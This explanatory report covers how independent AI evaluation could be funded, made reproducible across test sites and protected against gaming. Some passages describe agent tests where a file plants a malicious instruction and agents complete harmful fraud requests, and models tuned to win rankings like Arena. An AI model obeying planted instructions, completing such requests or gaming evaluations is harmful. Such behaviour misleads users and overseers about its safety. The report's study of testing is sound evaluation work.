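The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, is the model people most often cite for an industry levy. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it a fee or face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, oversees its budget. The fee pays for inspecting auditors, while companies still pay for their own audits. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the law.

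Since 1992, American drugmakers have paid fees, much like a levy, that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials. They can't take their applications to a more lenient American regulator instead.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry share the cost of the Health Effects Institute. Because both pay, neither can easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. The institute's research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the funders and of each other. But the institute studies pollution in general, so a single carmaker has less to lose from a bad result than it would in a crash test.

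Meta's funding of its Oversight Board is the most careful attempt to keep a company's money from influencing the people who judge it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to cover six years, into a trust and cannot withdraw it. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends one, so Meta can't sack a member over an unwelcome ruling. But Meta has topped up the trust from time to time, and the board could not continue indefinitely if Meta stopped.

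### A compulsory pool for testing AI

Kalkar and colleagues want to pay independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a way that combines the best parts of these models. Several US laws and bills would license or designate IVOs to check AI systems. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026, for instance, requires yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. Requiring an audit doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. All four co-authors work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in steady income for evaluators, but their design should be judged on its details.

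One of their examples is a school tutoring program built on a large AI company's model. Under their plan, the program would be evaluated roughly as follows.

A law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how much evaluation work it is likely to need, with a sliding scale that charges smaller firms less. A public body would approve the budget and the fees, and an outside auditor would check the accounts every year. The big AI developers would pay from the start, and businesses that build on their models, such as the tutoring company, would join later.

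A separately governed fund administrator collects the money, assigns the evaluators and pays them. It is part of the body that decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs, but AI companies and evaluators have no role in running it. The administrator doesn't see the evaluation findings, so it can't favour evaluators whose findings are convenient.

Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that names the version of the tutor, the question they will answer, their methods and the evidence they need. A committee oversees the choice, and its members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest. It rules out bidders that lack the skills or the security before it compares prices. If several bidders qualify, it can rotate the work among them or choose competitively. The tutoring company can object that an evaluator has a conflict or knows nothing about classrooms, but it can't choose the replacement.

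The evaluator gets paid in stages, for example after collecting the data, after handing over the evidence and after submitting the report. It has to use certified staff and follow its plan, or document and justify any changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

The fund keeps a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting a product after a repair. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator can veto this work. If the tutoring company disputes a technical finding, the reserve also pays a panel of other IVOs to review it.

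The plan also bars IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and Koivula and Tlaie say the auditor ignored signs of fraud.

#### Keeping the jobs apart

Kalkar and colleagues also want different bodies to set the rules, test against them and oversee the testers. Lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need independent evaluation, standards bodies would set the criteria, and IVOs would do the testing. The oversight body would check the IVOs' work and could revoke their status, but would never run evaluations. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would then decide what to do about the findings.

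If one body did all of this, it could hide its own mistakes. Suppose an IVO wrote the criteria for the tutor and then found that they missed a serious fault. Reporting this would embarrass the IVO. If a separate body had written the criteria, the IVO would have less to lose by reporting the problem.

The plan's main drawback is its complexity. It involves about a dozen kinds of organisation, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most important ones don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. The separation between the fund administrator and the oversight body is also weaker than the others, because one is part of the other. A director who wanted to punish an awkward evaluator might be able to do so through either office.

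#### How it compares with Gujarat

Like the Gujarat trial, the proposal uses a common pool and an evaluator that the company didn't choose, but it does less to reward accuracy. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched someone else's repeat measurements. An IVO would be paid for following the agreed plan with certified staff, which a careful evaluator can do and still reach the wrong answer.

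The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, and the results would affect which IVOs got work later. But reviewing another evaluator's records doesn't repeat the measurement. Under the current plan, the reserve would pay for repeat tests when there were documented signs of risk or doubtful evidence. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated readings at random, so an auditor couldn't avoid a repeat by making a report look unremarkable. Using part of the reserve for random repeats would be a simple improvement, though repeating an AI evaluation would usually cost far more than resampling a chimney.

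### The voluntary alternative

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that could start without a new law. Leading AI companies would each contribute a share, such as 0.05%, of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and donors could add to it.

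An independent non-profit would run the fund, taking advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them between companies after a set period so they don't grow too close to any one company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

A voluntary pool could start much sooner than the compulsory one, and it would be better than letting each company hire its own evaluator. But a company unhappy with its result could stop contributing. The International Accord, which clothing brands fund to improve safety in garment factories, has the same limitation, because only brands that sign up pay its sliding-scale fees.

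### Would either pool work?

#### Setting the fee

The Gujarat price war shows why the fee matters. If evaluators compete mainly on price, some will skip work the customer can't see. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this risk by comparing prices only among qualified bidders, but they don't propose a figure for the fee or the fund. Companies would lobby the public body to keep the amount low, and if they succeeded, evaluations could become shallow without anyone breaking a rule.

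A fixed percentage leaves less room for haggling, but capital spending is an odd basis for it. A developer that builds its own data centres spends much more on capital than one that rents computing power, even if their models need the same amount of testing. Contributions would also fall whenever companies cut capital spending, even if there was no less to test.

A compulsory fee doesn't discourage rivals from taking part in a test, because they can't avoid the fee by staying out. In the earlier example of three robot makers, a fee of 15 kept the middle one out of the test. If all three had to pay 15 whether or not they entered, the middle maker would enter just as it would a free test. A voluntary fund doesn't have this advantage, because a maker can avoid both the fee and the test.

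#### What a small evaluator can afford

A consultancy with five employees could struggle under the compulsory plan. It would have to write detailed bids without knowing whether it would win, certify its staff and pass security checks. The companies pay the fund in advance, but the fund pays evaluators in stages, so the consultancy would need savings or a loan to cover wages until the first payment. It would also have to pay for the additional testing if the oversight body found its conclusions unsupported.

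To help small and new evaluators compete, Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the paperwork to an evaluator's size, let small firms bid together or work as subcontractors, and set aside grants for new entrants. An advance payment for each job would also help. Without such measures, the work would probably go to a few large firms, and a fund with only three possible evaluators can't easily dismiss one.

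#### Who might capture the pool

Paying for tests through a shared fund protects AI companies from each other better than it protects the public from them. If several companies pay into the fund, none of them can easily buy a better score than its competitors. But all of them would benefit from easier tests, and they could press for those together.

A voluntary fund is especially vulnerable if one company supplies most of the money. If a fund had only two members, one at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range and one at the bottom, the larger would provide about 84% of the budget. The staff would know that its departure would threaten their jobs.

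A law protects a compulsory fund from that threat, but the companies can try to change the law. Gujarat's industries went to court to abolish the audit requirement and lost. Italian politicians had more success in December 2019, when large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in budget negotiations with the national government.

Personal ties could also influence a fund even if its rules stayed the same. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. Members of an assignment committee would probably come from that pool too. Disclosing shareholdings is straightforward, but it's harder to know what to do about a committee member whose friends and former colleagues work at the company under test.

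Drawing evaluators by lot, as Gujarat and Italy do, gives a committee fewer chances to do favours, but it can select someone without the right skills. In a later summary of Vannutelli's study, the benefits of the Italian reform were larger where the auditor had more expertise, and an expert in chatbots for schools may be useless at testing an agent that writes software. A committee could shortlist evaluators with the right skills and then draw one at random. That would work well with ten names on the list, but with only two, the company would have a fair chance of guessing who was coming.

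## How can two test sites be made to give the same answer?

Drawing an evaluator at random is fair only if every evaluator on the list would reach much the same result. If one laboratory scores a robot at 90% and another at 75%, the maker's result depends on the draw. Part of the gap may be chance, which more trials will reduce, but the rest comes from differences between the laboratories and will remain however many trials are run.

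### How many trials a claim needs

NIST's usual target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. The reliability figure means that the robot should succeed more than 80% of the time over the long run. With 80% confidence, a robot whose true reliability is 80% or lower should have at most a 20% chance of passing by luck.

Ten successes in a row sounds convincing, but a robot with a true reliability of exactly 80% would manage it 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. A clean run of ten therefore gives 89% confidence that the robot is better than that. NIST extends the test to 20 or 30 repetitions if the robot fails along the way. The calculation then gives the chance that an 80% robot would fail that many times or fewer:

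| Result | Chance for a robot that is only 80% reliable | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 1 failure in 10 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 failure in 20 | 7% | 93% |
| 2 failures in 20 | 21% | 79% |
| 3 failures in 30 | 12% | 88% |
| 4 failures in 30 | 26% | 74% |

A robot that fails early gets more chances to pass, which lowers the confidence that a pass provides. If the tester stops as soon as the robot reaches no failures in 10 trials, one in 20 or three in 30, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time will pass about 20% of the time. The whole procedure therefore gives about 80% confidence, which is the level NIST asks for.

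Sponsors can set a stricter target, but the number of attempts required rises quickly. For 80% confidence with no failures, a robot needs 8 successes to show 80% reliability, 16 to show 90%, 32 to show 95% and 161 to show 99%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they are not if, for example, the robot's track is slowly working loose.

### When the sites differ

ASTM E691 is a standard procedure for finding out how closely laboratories agree. Several laboratories test the same thing several times, and the organiser splits the variation in their results into two parts. One is repeatability, the variation within a single laboratory. The other is the variation between laboratories. Added together as variances, they give reproducibility:

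reproducibility variance = between-site variance + repeatability variance

If a robot succeeds 80% of the time and gets 25 attempts per test, chance alone gives its scores a standard deviation of 8 percentage points within one site. If differences between sites, such as lighting or a more slippery floor, have a standard deviation of 6 points, the reproducibility standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points.

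Two single results from different sites may then differ by about 28 points by chance, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation of 10 points. (The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, and the difference between two results varies √2 times as much as one result does.) If the robot scored 90% at one site and 65% at the other, the maker couldn't show that either site had made a mistake.

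The obvious response is to run the test several times at each site and average the scores. This helps less than one might hope:

| 25-attempt tests averaged at each site | Chance difference if sites vary by 6 points | Chance difference if sites vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points | 24 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 16 | 18 points | 10 points |

Running 400 attempts at each site instead of 100 narrows the difference only from 20 points to 18. Halving the variation between sites would narrow it to 14, even with 100 attempts. This is the practical reason to build tests from standard materials, such as NIST's plywood and plastic pipes.

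The organiser can also use E691 to identify a laboratory with unusual results. The procedure compares each laboratory's average with those of the others, and its scatter with the typical scatter. A shifted average might point to a badly placed camera, while unusually wide scatter might mean that staff are resetting the objects carelessly. E691 requires results from at least six laboratories before anyone publishes a precision figure.

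A site's quirks also matter less when it tests both rivals on the same bench, which is one reason to compare robots in pairs. A quirk still matters if it hurts only one rival, as the crooked camera did in ArmnetBench.

### Checking the laboratory

Accreditation bodies judge testing laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors look for trained staff, calibrated instruments, suitable methods and protection from commercial pressure. The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty in its measurements and keep records that let someone repeat the work.

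Accreditation can't make up for a vague test. If the written method doesn't specify the lighting, two accredited laboratories can follow it perfectly and still get different results.

Proficiency testing checks the results themselves. An organiser working to another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, gives many laboratories the same item to test and compares their results with a reference value. A common score divides a laboratory's error by the standard deviation the organiser allows. If the reference value for a robot is 80%, the allowed standard deviation is 6 points, and a laboratory reports 65%, its score is −2.5. Scores between −2 and 2 are normally acceptable, and scores below −3 or above 3 are failures. This laboratory's score falls between the acceptable and failing ranges, so it would get a warning.

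Robots are awkward to circulate among laboratories because they wear out along the way. An open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, would be much better because every laboratory could test an identical copy.

#### Fourteen identical cars

Crash-test engineers faced these problems decades ago, when a car's safety rating often rested on a single crash and people doubted how much one crash could show. *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability* (1984) describes how the US road-safety regulator investigated by crashing fourteen 1982 Chevrolet Citations, built one after another, into a barrier at 35 mph. Three test sites each crashed at least four. Using near-identical cars reduced one source of variation, repeating the test showed how consistent each site was, and comparing the three sites showed whether location mattered.

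Later repeat crashes in a newer frontal test were mildly reassuring. In one car the belts and airbags did not deploy consistently, and the readings from the dummy's legs varied widely. Yet no car would have received a different rating from its second crash. With broad grades, much of the variation between crashes doesn't change the rating, at least for cars that aren't close to a grade boundary.

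Test results can vary much more between laboratories than within one. In sled tests, which reproduce the jolt of a crash without wrecking a car, laboratories could repeat most of their own injury readings acceptably at 16 km/h, but some readings varied by up to 40% between laboratories. At 25 km/h, some varied by more than 100% between laboratories. The laboratories had set up their sleds differently.

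Crash-test dummies also need checking. For NHTSA's *WorldSID-50M Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests*, the regulator's own research centre and three independent laboratories repeatedly tested the same three side-impact dummies. NHTSA had published such a study in 2022 but repeated the work after minor changes to the dummy's chest.

### What to hold still when testing an agent

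A tester can copy a software sandbox exactly, but not a flight of wet stairs. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count an agent's tools and the starting state of its environment as part of the test's input, so a second site has to copy those as well as the list of tasks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an academic project based at Princeton, is the largest effort to standardise all this in one place. The team built shared software for running agents and used it for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. OpenAI donated access to its own models, but the team published all its logs, so rivals can check them.

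The models are old, so their scores matter less than what the researchers learned about measurement. The results depended heavily on the scaffold, the surrounding software that gives a model its prompts and tools and decides what happens after each step. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. Anthropic's Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

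This creates a conflict between reproducibility and neutrality. If every site uses BrowserUse, the sites are more likely to agree, but the test favours Anthropic. An organiser could run every model with both scaffolds, at twice the cost. It could also let each developer supply its own scaffold, much as NIST lets robot makers supply the operator. With that option, the test would measure the whole product, and a second site would need a copy of each developer's scaffold.

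Two sites that want the same answer from an agent have to fix at least these things:

- The model version and the company serving it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may serve a compressed version under the same name.
- The tools the agent can use.
- The scaffold, including every prompt.
- The limits on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), along with the computing power, which moved scores in Anthropic's experiments.
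- The environment image, a saved copy of the files, programs and settings that the agent starts with.
- The grader, whether it is a program, a person or another AI model, and its exact instructions.

Saving the environment image doesn't guarantee that it works. Some benchmark environments change after release because they depend on outside software. Kapoor and colleagues found that in about 40% of the failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent had hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). Among 19 agents, repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. If one site used the old version and another used the new one, they would therefore report different scores for the same agent but mostly rank agents in the same order.

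Copying a test setup exactly also copies its mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found that the official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the test, and they discarded the results obtained with it. A second site using the same scaffold would probably have got the same inflated scores, and readers would have taken the agreement as evidence that the scores were accurate.

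### Nine institutes test agents together

Governments have tried to work out common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under a different name, as a network of AI safety institutes. It has ten members and has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a small pilot in November 2024, and the second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, was about agents, and every member except the United States took part in it.

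Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, give the full results. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises who did what:

| Member | Fraud and leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
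| Singapore | Led, ran the main tests | – |
| UK | – | Led, ran tests |
| Australia | Translated, annotated | Ran tests, analysed results |
| EU AI Office | – | Ran tests, analysed results |
| France | Wrote tasks, translated, annotated, ran variations | – |
| South Korea | Translated, annotated, ran variations | Analysed results |
| Kenya | Wrote tasks, translated, annotated | Analysed results |
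| Canada | Translated, annotated | Analysed results |
| Japan | Translated, annotated | – |

#### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

Singapore gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people from the institutes then made their own judgements.

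The safer agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. Much of the variation between languages had causes other than differences in how safely the agents behaved.

Translating the tasks changed the test. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for Indian users but also slightly different. The Canadian team noticed that agents often completed harmful requests in English but only partly completed them in Farsi. This was because the agents kept failing to use the translated tools, not because they were more careful, and the team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

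Annotators also scored the same behaviour differently. They disagreed, for example, about whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were much readier than others to mark a run as impossible to score. The safer agent's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian analysis and 60% in the French one, perhaps because the two teams treated the unscorable runs differently.

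The AI judges were another source of disagreement. On average, one differed from the human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

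Singapore ran each model only once in each language, and two points correspond to about three tasks, so differences of a few points mean very little.

#### Hacking exercises

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on 119 hacking exercises. They agreed on a common starting set-up with ten attempts per task. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

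Most changes made little difference. Models solved almost no extra tasks when the limit of 2.5 million tokens was doubled, and running more than five attempts barely reduced the uncertainty. These findings may not hold for stronger models, which can make better use of more tokens.

Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse and Model F hardly changed as temperature rose, where temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Their list of key findings swaps the two models' names, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. Someone trying to reproduce the result from the summary would expect the wrong model to get worse.

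The difference probably comes from a setting that a second site could easily overlook. Model F, unlike Model E, could choose each token only from the 64 most likely candidates, which limits how strange its output can get at a high temperature. Two sites could therefore both report "temperature 1.15" and still run different tests.

Faults in the sandbox caused failures too. One task told the agent to use a file named "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that a person could open in an ordinary browser but the agent's virtual machine could not reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Many of the tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults don't account for every failure.

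### The same test, built twice

The third exercise mostly divided the work between institutes, so it provides little evidence of whether two of them would get the same answer. Singapore and South Korea tested this directly in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve ordinary office and customer-service tasks, six designed by each country. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send round the notes without revealing that its employer is considering suing that company.

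Both institutes used the same three models, the same AI judge and the same written criteria, and ran each job ten times per model. But each built its own software and its own copy of the working environment. The table shows how many runs out of 60 were completely correct and completely safe:

| Jobs designed by | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
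| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| South Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| South Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| South Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

Five of the six pairs agree closely, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of jobs. The exception is Model B on Singapore's jobs, which scored 58% in one country and 35% in the other. With 60 runs, chance within a single site would rarely produce a gap of more than about 18 points, so a difference between the two set-ups probably contributed to the gap.

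The gap came from how often Model B did the whole job correctly, not from safety, since it handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's. Baek and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the way each country simulated the user is a plausible one. In both countries, an AI model played the customer or manager. Singapore's software alternated turns between this model and the agent automatically, while in South Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. An agent that didn't call the tool would have had to guess.

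The simulated users were unreliable in other ways. One invented a flight confirmation number when the agent asked for booking details. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting like an assistant and offered to do the agent's work.

Similar overall success rates can also hide disagreement between sites. On South Korea's jobs, Model C succeeded completely about as often in both countries, but it met 90% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and only 74% in South Korea's. Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that hit its step limit, so the institutes would need a common rule for unfinished runs before comparing such percentages.

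The scoring went much better than in the larger exercise. In the sample that people checked, the judge agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for South Korea's. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is loose, but the narrower questions must have helped. The institutes asked whether any email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, instead of whether the agent had disclosed "sensitive information".

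Better wording might have prevented one remaining dispute. An agent read the titles of some bug reports but never opened the reports, which contained secrets. The judge passed the agent for keeping the secrets safe. A human annotator said the test had never happened, which seems right.

Rebuilding a test from a written description is harder than copying the software and gives less consistent results, but it better checks whether a result depends on one institute's programming. For a public ranking, where a few points might decide a contract, the sites should use the same software and then have someone else rebuild a sample of the tasks.

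### The network's written advice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for third-party testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance tells testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and all the settings, and to keep full logs from the model and the judge. Testers should also run each item several times and report the uncertainty.

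Under the guidance, scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts can vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. To stop testers from adjusting the prompts until the final score looks good, the network suggests tuning them on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest.

Testers should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a faulty copy of the model. They should look just as hard for mistakes when the scores match as when they differ, because checking only when they differ will bias the testers' results towards the developer's figure.

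The guidance does not cover agents, although many of its practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Until that further guidance is published, the lessons about simulated users, broken tools and token limits are in the exercise reports, where a new tester could easily miss them.

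### Who can run the test again?

A second site can check a result only if it can run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in all three joint exercises. In each, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya is their main example. In the second exercise, Kenya's institute annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers that Singapore had generated on its own testing platform. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and built tools for them. It also translated and annotated the Kiswahili material and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments.

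Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them that didn't run models. Canada has no documented model runs either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. The records also don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself.

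The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Running everything on one platform removes the variation between sites, and the stated aim was to improve methods rather than produce definitive scores. It would also have taken much longer for nine institutes to each build the same software. Kenya's staff are credited as co-authors, and the institutes did discuss how to define and score harmful behaviour.

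Still, the criticism matters to anyone relying on the results. Kiswahili was one of the AI judges' worst languages, and Kenya's annotators, who were best placed to notice, had little control over the judges. If they suspected that a low score came from a faulty tool rather than an unsafe agent, they might have had to ask Singapore to rerun the test.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A cheaper first step would be for each institute to rerun a small random sample of its own language's tasks on equipment it controls. Kenya could start with its ten fraud tasks. Testing two agents ten times on each task would take 200 runs and cost under $400 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, plus the staff time to check the runs.

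## How are shared tests protected against gaming?

Two test sites can get the same misleading score if the maker prepared the product for little besides the test. The product may have improved only on what the test measures, rather than on the broader ability the test is meant to assess. It may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Carmakers have done all three. In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder frontal test, the small overlap test, which strikes only one front corner of the car. At first about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. Almost all now earn a good rating. The slightly lower death rate among drivers of good-rated cars suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

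### Stronger on one side

For the first five years of its small overlap crash test, IIHS rated only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side, at the same 40 mph.

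| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches farther into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. On the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Only these two vehicles looked different on each side when the engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also crumpled much more on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

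Designing for the test explains only part of the gap. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the vehicle lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation.

In a smaller check that bears more directly on makers' incentives, IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test with the driver sitting on the right, so a maker with a global model has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a tiny sample, but the RAV4 was strong on both sides in the moderate overlap test and weak on the passenger's side in the small overlap test, which had previously been run only on the driver's side.

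David Zuby of IIHS said the institute had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But some makers kept to the driver's side for a long time. Ford reinforced that side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that the Escape then got a poor rating on the passenger's side. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and virtually every vehicle it tests now earns a good rating on both sides.

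### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a much worse case. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the notice, which lists steering wheel position and engine running time among the clues the software used. About 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008 may have had the software, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

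The driver's side of a RAV4 was strong and would have protected a driver who hit a tree with that corner of the car. Volkswagen's clean results, however, gave buyers almost no information about the car's emissions on the road. Repeating the official procedure would not have helped, because ten laboratories could have followed it perfectly and agreed closely on the wrong answer. Regulators found the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, and the EPA then told carmakers that it would add evaluations designed to look for similar software.

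### Twenty-seven private entries

The best-known dispute about gaming an AI ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons. It found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. It found no private entries from academic laboratories.

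Two identical copies of a small model, entered to measure the advantage, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise.

That is true, but a company that can pick its best score benefits from noise. A margin of about 21 points either way implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. If a company entered ten identical copies and published the best score, chance alone would raise the published score by about 17 points on average. With 27 copies, the gain would be about 22 points. Arena puts the gain at only 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes mean less noise. Arena also says the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

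Singh and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily.

New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. The selection is a benefit only if the version that wins more votes is better in general, not just better at winning votes.

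In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and compared it with a standard rival on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the real ranking. Still, a large gain on one test and a small gain elsewhere is what one would expect if a model improved only at what the test measures.

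Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this. Arena, which was defending its own product, says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. Even if this is correct, the contest may still favor large companies, which have far more versions to enter.

#### What Arena changed

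Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version the public could download.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that gets a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. A score from anonymous testing counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised to treat scores as preliminary only for companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel.

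Arena now also publishes a list of retired models, but it hasn't adopted the two changes that would limit selection most. Singh and colleagues proposed that it publish every score, including private ones, and limit companies to perhaps three private versions at a time. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model.

### Who had seen the maths problems?

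In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as a test that models could not have memorised because the problems were unpublished. It had a different weakness, because OpenAI had paid for it and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that.

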